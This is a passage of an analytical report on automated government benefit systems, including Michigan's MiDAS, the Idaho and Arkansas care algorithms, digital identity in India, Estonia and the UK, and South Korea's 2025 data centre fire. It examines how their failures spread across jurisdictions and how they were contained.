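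Michigan stopped making automated fraud decisions in August 2015, under pressure from the federal government, a federal lawsuit and the press, but it kept collecting money on the decisions it had already made. The state took tax refunds and wages from Mendyk until July 2016, and it agreed to suspend collection on the automated findings only when it settled the lawsuit in February 2017. Later that year it banned fraud findings based solely on a discrepancy found by a computer and began refunding $20.8 million.

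The table compares MiDAS with Robodebt, using rounded populations of 10 million for Michigan and 25 million for Australia.

| | MiDAS | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| People accused or charged | 49,910 | About 433,000 |
| Share of population | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Detection time | A few months to just over a year | About four months after the full automated rollout, despite earlier legal warnings |
| Time from detection to halt | 8 to 19 months | Almost three years |
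| Time from first cases to halt | 22 months | 52 months |

Robodebt, the national scheme, probably attracted public attention sooner, as its size would suggest, but Michigan stopped its system much faster. MiDAS accused about 23 people per 100,000 residents a month, and Robodebt charged about 33. Some of the people MiDAS accused had committed fraud, so its rate of false accusations was lower than 23. Even so, the gap between the two schemes is due at least as much to Robodebt running longer as to its faster pace.

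Michigan may have stopped sooner than Australia partly because the federal government oversaw its program. Australia's government had designed the scheme it needed to stop, whereas the US Department of Labor could question Michigan's methods without admitting a mistake of its own. The department also controlled the state's administrative grants.

Compensation took far longer. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven judges held that people can seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights if no other adequate remedy exists. Grant Bauserman had appealed in time, but the agency took his tax refund before it conceded that he had been eligible. A court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by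 Court of Claims* (2024).

According to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023), only people who had paid or lost tax refunds without a chance to defend themselves qualified for the settlement. The claimants' lawyers put the number of claimants at more than 3,000 in Pitt Law PC's *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*. Two of the contractors settled a separate case for a total of $180,000. According to a summary in Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that the agency's supervisors were not liable because the plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law. Officials and suppliers elsewhere who followed these cases would have seen little personal risk in building a similar system.

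### Care algorithms in Idaho and Arkansas

Idaho used a statistical formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities on Medicaid. The formula predicted each person's needs from historical data. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented the claimants, its designers had to discard two-thirds of the records because of errors and figures that made no sense. The state's own tests had also found unexplained differences between regions.

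The claimants sued in January 2012. In March 2016 a federal judge ordered the state to add substantial safeguards, as the ACLU of Idaho's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare* (2016) reports. Idaho then agreed to finish a fair replacement by 2020. The court later set a final deadline of 2022, but the system was still unfinished in 2024, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool*. The court appointed a special master that year to supervise the work.

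Arkansas introduced a different algorithm in January 2016. Until then, assessors had wide discretion over how many hours of care to give claimants, according to the Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. The new method sorted people into groups that determined their hours. About 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by a lawyer who represented some of them.

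Seven people sued in January 2017, and within two weeks a judge barred Arkansas from cutting their hours. The court did not bar the algorithm statewide until May 2018. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* explains that the state had not given proper notice when it adopted the rule. The ruling therefore did not establish that the algorithm measured people's needs badly, and the state could have brought it back after giving proper notice. The legislature later told officials to abandon it.

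Arkansas's next system was simpler but also used algorithms. It found 30% of the people on the programme entirely ineligible, and many lost their care before they could appeal. According to the lawyer's account, Legal Aid of Arkansas had warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal. If so, Arkansas did not learn even from its own failure, at least about the right to appeal.

### Whether the lessons travelled

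In the best-documented case of one state's lesson reaching others, the federal government passed it on. On 1 October 2015, less than two months after Michigan halted its automated decisions, the U.S. Department of Labor sent every state's unemployment agency *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16* (2015). The letter requires agency staff, rather than an automated system, to decide whether someone committed fraud. States must also verify computer matches independently and hear the claimant's side before they demand money back.

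The letter doesn't mention Michigan, but it addresses almost every step at which MiDAS went wrong. In later guidance, the U.S. Department of Labor also told states to try to confirm weekly earnings with the employer before establishing an overpayment, which would catch the errors that averaging creates. Because these rules are conditions of federal grants, states have more reason to follow them than a warning from another state. The letter asks administrators to review their own procedures, but not to report what they find. It also covers only unemployment insurance, so it did not protect people on Medicaid in Idaho or Arkansas.

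Michigan drew on other states' experience after the scandal. It hired the former director of Utah's highly rated unemployment programme to run its agency, and invited a centre run jointly by the states' workforce association and the Department of Labor to review its procedures. Copying other states had not helped much the first time, when CSG studied their practices before advising Michigan on fraud detection.

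There is less sign of learning with the care algorithms. Arkansas adopted its method two months before the Idaho ruling, but the lawsuit there was already four years old. Arkansas then defended its method for another two years. In July 2018, two months after the Arkansas ruling, Washington, DC introduced a new scoring algorithm. By the following April it had reassessed 1,591 people, and 14% had lost their home care because they no longer met the threshold. When advocates asked the city to give everyone who lost care a copy of their assessment and scores, officials replied that due process did not require it.

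These systems differed, and courts in one state do not bind those in another. An official in Washington could reasonably have read the Arkansas judgment as a lesson about announcing rules properly. Volden found that states did abandon welfare policies that failed elsewhere, but those failures appeared in employment and poverty figures. When an algorithm cuts someone's care from 40 hours to 30, the cut does not show up in national statistics.

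Secrecy makes it even harder for states to learn from one another. Osman and colleagues obtained detailed information about the algorithms of only five jurisdictions, and several other states refused their requests, partly because of suppliers' trade secrets. Missouri, by contrast, published both the draft and final versions of its algorithm, so other states could have studied its scoring rules before writing their own.

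### What separate states still share

States that decide separately often buy from the same suppliers. The count for Deloitte comes from NPR's July 2026 report, and the other counts come from Osman and colleagues and the ACLU of Idaho.

| Supplier | Product | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | Systems that control access to benefits | At least 25 states |
| interRAI | Home care assessment | More than 25 states |
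| American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities | Supports Intensity Scale, which measures how much help a disabled person needs | 20 states and Washington, DC |

Idaho and other states used the Supports Intensity Scale to assess Medicaid recipients. Its publisher did not let recipients see the manual that explains how the assessment works, so they could not check whether an assessor had scored them correctly. Idaho asked for permission to follow this policy, and a federal judge ruled in 2023 that it was unconstitutional. The ruling applied only to Idaho, so people in the other states would have had to bring their own cases.

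The interRAI assessment has a weakness that its users can share. Most of its questions cover only the previous three days, whereas Washington's earlier assessment covered seven. Suppose someone needs help one day a week, after a regular hospital treatment. If the assessor visits on a random day, a three-day period has a 57% chance of missing the treatment, while a seven-day period would always include it. Washington's officials argued that people remember three days more accurately and can ask to reschedule. That may be right on average, but relying on people to reschedule puts the burden on those who may not know why the dates matter.

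Each state then scores the answers in its own way, so sharing a questionnaire is less dangerous than sharing a complete decision system. If an assessor underestimates someone's need for help with dressing, for example, the person may lose care in one state but keep it in another.

States that share a supplier don't always share the same faults. FAST Enterprises adapted its standard GenTax software for MiDAS, but the rules that treated a failure to respond as fraud came from Michigan. Another state could have used the same software safely with different rules. The risk is greater when states reuse the rules or the code that implements them, as Tennessee did with components of Georgia's Medicaid system. Michigan later chose Deloitte to replace MiDAS under a $78 million contract, Bridge Michigan reported, so it will share a supplier with many more states than before.

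States also rely on the same data. Companies such as ID.me check claimants' identities, and the credit bureau Equifax sells payroll records that agencies use to verify income. One wrong payroll record could affect claims in several programmes or states.

The U.S. Department of Labor supports another shared source, a central data hub that checks unemployment claims from participating states. It looks for suspicious people, email domains and foreign internet addresses, and for claims made in several states. The department offers it for free and expects states to connect. If the hub wrongly listed a small email provider as suspicious, claimants who use that provider could face delays across the country.

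States have good reason to share this information, because a thief caught in Ohio can try again in Nevada if the two states don't compare claims. Criminals stole an estimated $100 billion to $135 billion in unemployment benefits during the pandemic, according to government figures cited by Gilman, and some used automated programs to file claims in several states.

Federal policy can be a common cause of failures across states. Before the 2015 letter, the Department of Labor had pressed states to reduce improper payments, which gave all of them a reason to look harder for fraud. The federal government also approved Arkansas's home care programme on the understanding that the state would use an "objective tool" to allocate hours. Both policies encouraged states to replace staff judgment with something more uniform, though neither specified a harmful algorithm.

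### What fragmentation contained and what it cost

MiDAS harmed people only in Michigan, which has about 3% of the US population. A national system that accused people at the same rate for the same 22 months would have accused about 1.6 million people. It might have been stopped sooner, but it would have had to stop within about three weeks to accuse no more people than MiDAS did.

Other states also provided a comparison. According to Bridge Michigan, claimants' inadvertent mistakes accounted for 78% of improper benefit denials in Michigan, the highest share in the nation. With a single national system, officials might have assumed that so many mistakes were unavoidable. The share of Michigan's jobless residents who qualified for benefits also fell from 40% to 27% by 2019. But the state had tightened its eligibility laws two years before it launched MiDAS, so the software can't be the only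 cause of that decline.

When failures are contained within individual states, other states can go on to make similar mistakes. If 20 states each cut care for 4,000 people, as Arkansas may have done, the 80,000 people affected would outnumber those accused by MiDAS. They would have to fight the cuts in 20 sets of courts, and each case might get only local news coverage. In Washington, the 14% who lost care were about 220 people, too few for a national inquiry but probably enough to justify one if the same thing was happening elsewhere.

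Small governments also struggle to hire people who can check what they buy. Levy and colleagues note that tight budgets make systems meant to do more with less appeal especially to local governments. States face the same staff shortage. Michigan dismissed most of its fraud investigators as it installed MiDAS, and Idaho relied on a formula even after its own tests revealed problems. A national agency could afford a permanent team of statisticians, though Australia's large agency still ignored its pilot results.

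Fragmented adoption also causes delays. When the pandemic pushed benefit applications online, many states had outdated systems and too few staff to meet demand. Each state that modernises has to choose a supplier, adapt the software to its laws and transfer old records. The transfer can create new errors. A fault in importing data often left Michigan's MiDAS system without the information needed to judge a case, according to records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

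### AI and federal pressure in 2025 and 2026

Osman and colleagues found that by October 2025 every state used automated tools to decide who could get home care through Medicaid. These tools range from spreadsheets and decision trees to computer code, and many are not AI. Fraud detection is moving further toward AI. Gilman describes states buying systems that combine government records with data from private companies to predict fraud. Claimants usually can't find out which data a system used or how. If suppliers buy their data from the same brokers, competing products could flag the same innocent person.

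The federal government has promoted similar methods by example. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body set up by the Trump administration, alleged widespread fraud in federal programmes. Gilman reports that the department dismissed workers and replaced them with AI to detect fraud. This did not oblige states to do the same, but it resembles Michigan's decision to lay off investigators and rely on software.

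The threat of losing federal money puts more direct pressure on states. In Minnesota, criminals stole from food, housing and other welfare programmes, apparently by exploiting automated systems. In January 2026 the administration cited the scandal when it froze $10 billion in child care and welfare funding for five Democratic-led states, although the crimes had no connection to states other than Minnesota. A governor who fears losing funds over fraud has a strong reason to buy detection software quickly, and many governors could feel that pressure at once. The result could be close to a simultaneous national rollout, with no mandate and no single authority responsible for stopping it.

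The 2015 rule still offers some protection in unemployment insurance, since it has no expiry date and applies to any automated system. A state can use AI to find suspicious claims, but its staff must investigate and decide whether fraud occurred. The U.S. Department of Labor also expects states to consider how they will investigate the cases that a new tool flags. Michigan's 44% reversal rate shows that a human decision may offer little protection if the employee sees only the evidence the computer selected. Calling employers and claimants would give staff more information, but it takes time, and agencies often buy these systems to save time.

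## National digital identity systems

American states have to verify a claimant's identity before deciding whether they qualify for a benefit, and many states buy that check from the same few companies. Other governments run identity checks themselves for the whole population. India has issued identity numbers to more than a billion people, and Estonia has given nearly all its residents an identity card with a chip. The United Kingdom announced a national scheme in September 2025 and dropped it ten months later.

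National digital identity systems consist mostly of conventional software and cryptography, not AI. Fingerprint and face matching are closer to AI because they estimate how similar two images are, and many newer systems were trained on examples to do this. An AI agent that handles claims also needs the identity service to confirm who the claimant is, so it can do little when that service fails.

### How an identity check works

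Enrolment creates a person's digital identity. An official or an app checks their documents and may record their face or fingerprints. In the UK, enrolling typically requires a phone that can read a passport's chip and record a short video, according to the National Audit Office's *Managing digital identity* (2026). People without a passport or a recent phone need another way to enrol.

Each time people use a service, they authenticate by entering a password, inserting a card or placing a finger on a scanner to show that they are the person who enrolled. Two scans of the same finger are never identical, so the software calculates how similar the new scan is to the one taken at enrolment and accepts any score above a threshold. A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also turns away more genuine users.

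The service then has to link the person to the right record. The National Audit Office stresses that a shared login doesn't do this automatically. Someone may appear under a maiden name in one database and a married name in another, with a different address in each. GOV.UK Verify, an earlier British login service, didn't solve this problem, and government bodies never adopted it at scale.

A single number for each person makes it far easier to link records across services. But a thief who steals the number, or an official who mistypes it, can affect every service that relies on it. Some governments therefore give each sector its own identifier, or replace the number with a token that works in only one place.

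Sharing one identity check across services concentrates wrongful refusals on fewer people. Suppose five services each run their own check, and each check wrongly refuses 1% of people, independently of the others. About 5% of people lose at least one service, and almost nobody loses all five. If the services share one check with the same error rate, 1% of people lose all five. The average number of services lost per person is the same, but someone who loses food aid, a pension and health cover together can't rely on one of them to get by without the others.

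### Four kinds of identity failure

| Fault | What happens | Who loses access | How people notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | The identity service or its network stops | Everyone who needs it at that moment | Within minutes |
| False rejection | The check fails to recognise a genuine person | Scattered individuals, often the same ones each time | Only if they complain or staff count refusals |
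| Missing link | The service can't find the record that belongs to the person | People with incomplete or inconsistent records | Slowly, because they look ineligible |
| Security flaw | An attacker could impersonate the holder | Nobody, until the authorities disable the identity | Perhaps never, unless an expert looks |

Outages are the easiest failures to recognise. In 2025, for example, a data centre fire cut South Koreans off from their mobile identity cards. False rejections are harder to measure, because an average rate doesn't show who is affected. If a scanner rejects 5% of attempts at random, only about one person in 8,000 will fail three times in a row. But if 2% of people have fingerprints too worn by age or manual work to ever match, scanners in a food programme for 800 million people would reject 16 million of them every time.

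A missing link between a person's identity number and ration card needs a different repair, because replacing scanners does not connect the two.

### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

In 2010 India began issuing Aadhaar numbers, 12-digit identifiers linked to each resident's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. It had issued more than 850 million by June 2015, according to Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar's *Building State Capacity* (2016). No major welfare scheme had built the number into its payments by June 2014, but in 2017 the central government made Aadhaar a condition of buying subsidised food, to which about 800 million people were entitled.

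The state of Andhra Pradesh had already tried a similar system. It issued smartcards to pension recipients and to workers in a scheme that guarantees rural households 100 days of paid work a year. Previously, wages passed through several government offices to a post office, and local officials often collected the cash on workers' behalf. An official could report that a worker had earned 150 rupees instead of 100, hand over 90 and keep 60.

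The smartcard typically stored a person's fingerprints and bank details. Recipients inserted it into a device that a local woman operated in their village for a bank's contractor. The device randomly selected one of their ten fingers to scan and compared the scan with the prints on the card. Because the comparison happened on the device, a fault in a distant database could not stop it.

The government had restarted the project in eight districts where the original banks had made little progress, and it agreed to let a lottery decide the order in which subdistricts got smartcards. Of the 296 subdistricts, 112 were to get them first, 139 next and 45 last. The middle group gave the researchers time to survey households before the last group switched. The first and last groups together had about 19 million people, and their rollouts were more than two years apart.

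Smartcards carried only about half of the payments after two years, but workers still spent 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment and received it about six to ten days sooner. Household earnings from the work scheme rose by 24% while government spending on it did not change, so more of the money reached workers. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that the share that leaked fell by 12.7 percentage points, or 41%. Leakage from pensions fell by 47%, from a much lower starting point.

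They also checked whether the cards had shut people out. The share of households that got work through the scheme rose by seven percentage points, from 42%. The cards made it harder for officials to claim wages for people who had done no work, and officials seem to have responded by arranging more real work. Pension enrolment did not change.

Poor households did no worse on average, and households in smartcard areas did at least as well as those elsewhere at every point in the distribution. This is reassuring but can't rule out individual losses, because the distribution would look the same if one widow lost her pension and another in similar circumstances gained one.

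The reform changed both who paid people and how they proved their identity. Payments became faster throughout the villages that switched, even for people without a card, so the new payment agents were probably the reason. Theft fell only among people who had cards. This comparison between people with and without cards is less certain than the main results, because the lottery didn't decide who got a card within a village. But it suggests that a government could speed up payments without taking fingerprints.

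### Aadhaar in Jharkhand's ration shops

From 2016, Jharkhand, a poorer state in eastern India, introduced Aadhaar fingerprint checks at the ration shops where families bought subsidised food, but the service did not improve. The same dealers continued to run the shops. The usual device compared a customer's fingerprint with the central Aadhaar database over the internet, so a family could buy its rations only if the connection worked, the fingerprint was readable and at least one member's Aadhaar number was correctly linked to the ration card.

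*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) studied this reform using another lottery, which set the order in which 132 subdistricts with about 15 million people adopted it. Authentication by itself reduced neither theft nor government spending. The average family received about as much food as before but had more trouble collecting it. The 23% of families who had not linked an Aadhaar number beforehand received 10% less.

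In mid-2017 the state began using the electronic sales records to decide how much grain to send each shop. Suppose a dealer receives grain for 100 families a month, records 90 sales and secretly sells the rest. After ten months, the records show a full month's supply in stock, so the state sends nothing the next month. But the dealer has already sold that grain, and the 90 families who buy there find the shop empty.

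Theft fell at this stage, but some of the saving came from cuts to families' rations. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 million to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. The state could have avoided much of this by writing off the old balances and holding dealers accountable only for new deliveries. Its sales records may have been accurate, but the state was wrong to assume that unsold grain was still in the shop.

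The economist Jean Drèze and co-authors object, in Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, that summaries of the study gave the impression that the experiment showed that authentication reduced theft. They are right about the experiment, because the reduction followed the change in grain deliveries, which the state introduced in the early and late areas at the same time. The evidence about that change is therefore weaker than the evidence from the lottery, since it depends more on comparing the months before and after the change.

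### Why one reform helped and the other hurt

| | Andhra Pradesh | Jharkhand |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Wages and pensions | Subsidised food |
| Main improvement for recipients | Payment agents in the village | None at the shop |
| Where the device compared fingerprints | On the card | In a central database |
| People without a linked identity | Collected cash against a paper list | Often had no reliable alternative |
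| Effect of the randomised stage | Higher earnings and less theft | No average gain, and less food for unlinked families |

The fallback probably mattered most. Andhra Pradesh moved a village to the new system once 40% of recipients had enrolled, but the payment agent still gave cash to the rest and recorded it by hand. In Jharkhand, a customer whose fingerprint failed could in principle use a code sent to a registered phone, but this was little help to someone with no phone, or with no Aadhaar number to register it under.

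A generous fallback for people without cards can defeat the purpose of an identity check, because if most of them are fictitious, corrupt officials can go on collecting cash in their names. Yet theft fell by two-fifths with only half of the payments on cards. Muralidharan and colleagues had thought it might hardly fall until nearly everyone had a card and manual payments stopped.

The two states also had different goals. Andhra Pradesh's leaders were strongly committed to the work scheme, and they paid banks a commission on the money that reached villages through the new system. In Jharkhand, the reform mainly aimed to stop food from going missing. A government that judges success by grain saved can mistake cutting off a hungry family for removing a fictitious one, since both reduce the amount it has to send.

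Warnings from local officials in Andhra Pradesh were hard to interpret because some who had profited from the old system tried to delay the cards by citing the problems the cards caused for recipients. A minister who heard only these complaints might have cancelled a useful reform, while one who had learned to distrust them might have ignored a real disaster. The household surveys gave the state evidence that did not depend on officials who stood to lose money.

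Both reforms were government mandates affecting millions of people, and introducing them in stages allowed researchers to measure their effects. However, neither lottery gave anyone the power to stop the next stage if the first went badly. The 40% rule in Andhra Pradesh tested whether a village was ready to start, regardless of whether earlier villages had suffered. Jharkhand extended authentication to the comparison areas before the researchers published their results.

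### Estonia's faulty chips

Estonians use the chip in their identity card to vote online, sign documents, transfer money and pay taxes, and 98% of them have a card, according to Global Voices' *Identity Theft Risk Prompts Estonia to Block the Certificates* (2017). On 30 August 2017, an international team of researchers warned Estonia's Information System Authority about a flaw in nearly 750,000 cards issued since October 2014, according to the Estonian bank LHV's customer notice *Important information for ID-card users*. Later official counts were 760,000 and 800,000, in a country of 1.3 million people.

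Each card holds a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign documents and prove its owner's identity. The matching public key is available to anyone. These cards used RSA, a method in which the public key contains the product of two very large prime numbers, and the private key is safe only while nobody can work out those primes. Finding the primes is easy for a small number such as 15, which is 3 times 5, but practically impossible for a number of about 600 digits, provided the chip chose its primes at random.

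The software on these chips chose primes that followed a pattern. An attacker who knew the pattern had far fewer possibilities to try and could eventually calculate the private key from the public one. The attacker could then have impersonated the owner and signed or decrypted documents without the card, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018).

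The government announced the problem within a week. It recommended that people sign up for Mobile-ID, which stores its keys on a phone's SIM card and did not have the flaw, as ERR News' *Potential security risk* (2017) reported. Officials weighed the certain disruption of suspending the cards against an attack that was still theoretical, and left the cards in use for two months while engineers prepared an update. Local elections with online voting went ahead in October.

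On 4 November 2017, 66 days after researchers warned of a flaw in Estonia's electronic ID cards, the state suspended the certificates that allowed 760,000 cards to work online. Prime Minister Jüri Ratas said that nobody knew of any identity theft but that the threat "has become real", according to *Estonia blocks electronic ID cards* (2017). The suspension caused the mass failure, since the flaw had not yet locked anyone out of a service.

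Several arrangements limited the disruption from that failure. The cards remained valid for travel and collecting prescriptions, and about 35,000 people who needed their cards for work, including doctors and officials, could update them first, according to ITPro's *Ex-Estonian president*. Other cardholders could renew their certificates from a home computer. About 330,000 cards, or 43% of those suspended, had been updated a month later, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). Many of the rest may have belonged to people who rarely used them online.

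### Why Estonia could act quickly

The fault was unusually easy for outsiders to prove. The researchers could find the pattern by studying keys that the chips had produced, without needing government files, anyone's permission or thousands of complaints. The authority could then list every affected card by its date of issue, whereas the Dutch authorities had to reconstruct each family's case to remedy the childcare benefits scandal.

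The state could also repair the cards without replacing them. The chips could use a different kind of key, so the Estonian Information System Authority and local companies wrote software to switch them over. Without this option, Estonia would have had to print and hand out three-quarters of a million new cards while people waited without online access.

Officials also had a deadline, because the researchers planned to publish their method that autumn. The officials could blame a foreign manufacturer, so the problem was less embarrassing for them to admit than Robodebt was for the officials who had designed it.

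A separate flaw, in older Estonian cards with a different chip, took much longer to correct. In February 2017 Arnis Paršovs, a researcher at the University of Tartu, told the authority that the manufacturer had generated some private keys outside the chip and copied them onto cards. Anyone who kept a copy of a key could have posed as the card's owner. Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional* reported that more than 70,000 cards had this fault. In 2018, when about 12,500 of them were still in use, officials gave their owners two weeks to replace them. Estonia's small, technically skilled government took more than a year to act on this warning, compared with about two months for the warning about the other flaw.

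Spain and Slovakia used the same chips in their identity cards, and the Estonian Information System Authority describes Estonia's cards as a negligible share of the devices affected worldwide. Estonia's former president complained that other governments were keeping quiet about the flaw. A country can build its own identity system and still share a fault with foreign governments through a supplier, and its citizens may have to rely on those governments to disclose it.

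Vumetric's *Lessons Learned from the Estonian National ID Security Flaw* (2017) summarises Estonia's own review, which concluded that the country should depend less on one identity platform, promote several alternatives and improve its capacity to update cards. One company still supplies each generation of cards. Think Digital Partners' *Digital identity global roundup* (2026) reports that the newest come from Thales under an eight-year contract. Phone-based alternatives therefore matter more than the choice of card supplier, because they let people keep using their digital identity when every card has the same fault.

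### The United Kingdom's abandoned plan

In September 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced a digital ID for the UK, to be in place by 2029. The government said the ID would not be mandatory in general, but people would have needed it to prove their right to work, according to New Vision's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026). That would have made it compulsory for most people who wanted a new job.

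The requirement would have made the system a single point of failure for otherwise separate hiring decisions. If the system had been unable to verify 0.5% of a workforce of 30 million, 150,000 people could not have changed jobs until someone corrected the error, even if employers wanted to hire them.

Nearly three million people signed a parliamentary petition against the UK government's digital ID plan, and critics feared that it would increase surveillance, according to SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026). The government dropped its plan to make the ID compulsory for work. In *Rewiring the state* (June 2026), members of parliament on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee welcomed a voluntary scheme but said its design, cost and scope were still uncertain. The estimated cost was £1.8 billion over three years.

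On 10 June the UK government was still bringing in business and civil society leaders to help build the digital ID system, according to the Cabinet Office's *Business and civil society leaders brought together* (2026). Five weeks later a spokesperson for Andy Burnham, the incoming prime minister, said that Burnham would shelve it and spend the time and money on priorities such as the cost of living. The UK case shows that public opposition can stop a compulsory system before launch, when cancelling it inconveniences few people. Because the system never launched, the case provides no evidence about how it would have worked.

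Employers must still check that new staff have the right to work, and can do so digitally. The National Audit Office counts 275 private firms that offer such checks and similar services. A failure at one need not stop the others. However, McConvey (2026) reports in *UK digital ID providers improve accessibility, but biometric alternatives lag* that an official review found gaps in the providers' alternatives to biometric checks and in their testing across demographic groups. Someone whose face one provider's software can't match may have the same trouble with another's.

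The market may also become more centralised than one would expect from the number of firms. The government is still developing a digital wallet, a phone app that holds official documents such as a driving licence. Burt (2026), in *UK guidance indicates only gov’t digital ID wallet will get primary credentials*, describes guidance under which only the government's wallet would receive the original digital documents. Private providers would work with credentials derived from them. If the government issued a document with the wrong date of birth, every provider could repeat the error.

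### Weighing a common identity

The financial case for a common identity can be strong. Smartcards for a work scheme in Andhra Pradesh saved workers time worth an estimated $4.5 million, slightly more than the cards cost to introduce and run. They also reduced theft from the scheme by $38.5 million a year. Once people have enrolled, they don't have to prove who they are to each new office, and offices don't have to pay to repeat the check.

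Speed matters most in an emergency. In the spring of 2020, India's government paid 500 rupees a month for three months into the basic bank accounts of about 200 million women, many of whom had used Aadhaar to open them. The women did not have to apply. A government without such accounts or reliable identity records has to take applications during the crisis, when offices are closed and some applications are fraudulent. But women who had no account, or whose account was linked to someone else's Aadhaar number, received nothing.

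The harder choice is how much fraud to tolerate to avoid excluding people. Suppose a ration list has 1,000 names, of which 100 are fictitious, and 30 of the 900 real families can't authenticate. If the state requires everyone to authenticate, it stops all 100 false claims but cuts off the 30 families. If it instead lets village officials vouch for people who can't, and corrupt officials vouch for half of the fictitious names, it stops 50 false claims and feeds every real family. The strict rule stops 50 more false claims but denies food to 30 families, which seems a bad tradeoff when people need the benefit to eat.

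Voluntary use also helps a government notice when the service gets worse. The National Audit Office concludes that, outside countries with a history of mandatory identity systems, people adopt a digital identity if they find it useful. If an update causes the system to reject older users, some will go back to paper, and officials will see usage fall. Under compulsory use, the same people have to keep trying, so the number of attempts may even rise while the service gets worse.

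A government can order its agencies to accept a common identity without requiring the public to use it. Andhra Pradesh did roughly this when it switched whole villages to a new payment system but kept paying people who had no card. This approach requires the government to staff a second payment method and protect it against fraud, and finance ministries will be tempted to close it once most people have enrolled. By then, the people still using it are likely to include many whom the identity check can't recognise.

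## The 2025 data centre fire in South Korea

In September 2025, a fire cut South Koreans off from their mobile identity cards and disrupted welfare websites, the internet post office and the customs, police and fire agencies. Their systems ran from one building in Daejeon, where the National Information Resources Service (NIRS) hosts computers for much of the government. These were conventional databases and websites rather than AI, and no fault in their software caused the failure.

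### A safety measure that started a fire

The fire began during work to make the building safer. In 2022 a fire at a private data centre had knocked out KakaoTalk, the country's dominant messaging app. NIRS recognised that the lithium backup batteries in its server rooms posed a similar danger and decided to move them to the basement. The Daejeon centre had kept its batteries there when it opened in 2005 and began placing them among the servers after 2012, according to the National AI Strategy Committee's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a government plan for rebuilding public computing.

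On the evening of 26 September 2025, workers were dismantling battery racks on the fifth floor. They had switched off only one of the eight racks and had not properly insulated the cables, according to Herald Business's *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공”* (2026). Sparks started a fire that destroyed 384 batteries and took nearly 22 hours to put out, according to The Korea Times' *Citizens brace for prolonged disruptions after blaze knocks out gov't data center*.

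The fire burned out one server room, but every system in the building stopped. Between 2:50 and 6:20 the next morning, staff shut down the remaining systems to protect them from heat. They couldn't restart any of them until they had repaired the cooling on the lower floors and then the network and security equipment. Even undamaged servers on the second floor were therefore off for at least 37 hours.

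The post office and the customs agency used different software and answered to different ministers, so a bug in one system would not necessarily have affected the other. But both systems ran in the same building and depended on its power and cooling, so better software at each agency would not have removed the shared risk. The failure also prevented banks that relied on government identity checks from opening accounts for some mobile customers.

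### From 647 systems to 709

Officials first counted 647 affected systems, of which 436 served the public and 211 were internal. The fire had directly damaged 96 of them, and staff had shut down the other 551 as a precaution. On 9 October the government raised the total to 709. It could get an accurate count only after restoring N-TOPS, the centre's internal management system, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*.

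For 13 days, the government did not know exactly what it had lost, because the fire had also disabled the system that kept track of what it had. A Chinese province could have the same problem if it kept its only register of AI models in its computing centre.

### Backups in the same building

A government can protect a system by running it at two sites at once, so that one keeps working if the other fails. It can also keep a second server on standby, or copy the data continuously and find a replacement server after a disaster. An ordinary backup preserves data only up to the last copy, and staff may need weeks to rebuild the service.

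Only 28 of the 647 systems (4.3%) had a backup server ready to take over, and another 19 had storage that was copied continuously, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025). None of the 96 damaged systems had a backup server. The National AI Strategy Committee found that NIRS ran no system at two sites at once. The later national audit found that 54 of the 709 systems had some form of disaster recovery, but staff managed to use it for only seven.

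Many systems had ordinary backups, but 237 kept the backup in the same server room as the original, which protects against a broken disk but not a fire.

The worst data loss was on the G-Drive, a shared drive where officials kept their work documents. It held 858 terabytes, according to BEST Magazine, a battery trade publication. About 191,000 officials in 74 agencies lost their files there. NIRS had not backed up the drive because it was so large.

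### Ninety-five days to full recovery

Officials warned in the first days that the disruption could last up to two weeks. It lasted more than three months.

| Date | Systems restored | Days since the fire |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September, afternoon | 73 of 647 | 3 |
| 9 October | 193 of 709 | 13 |
| 14 November | 693 of 709 | 49 |
| 30 December | All 709 | 95 |

The last 16 systems came back only after staff moved them to a centre in another city, Daegu. NIRS had not set target restoration times based on each system's importance, so it began with the most heavily damaged rooms. Of the 58 systems with the highest recovery priority, 12 took more than three weeks to restore, according to Financial News' *BAI* (2026).

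### Reporting diseases without the disease-reporting system

The fire stopped the Infectious Disease Information System, which collects reports from doctors and laboratories across the country. Doctors must immediately report the most dangerous diseases, such as Middle East respiratory syndrome, and must report others, such as measles, within 24 hours. A version with backups in several regions was under development but not yet fully working.

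The Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency set up three substitutes:

- Its telephone hotline took reports of the most dangerous diseases.
- For diseases with a 24-hour limit, doctors phoned or faxed local health centres, whose staff entered the cases in an online form from the Korean company Naver. The agency had the form ready within a day.
- Hospitals and clinics that monitor common illnesses such as influenza uploaded spreadsheets through Google Forms.

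Staff at regional centres checked doubtful entries by phone. The forms left out patients' names and identity numbers to protect privacy. The system returned on 28 October, 32 days after the fire, and local staff then also had to enter the official reports from the outage.

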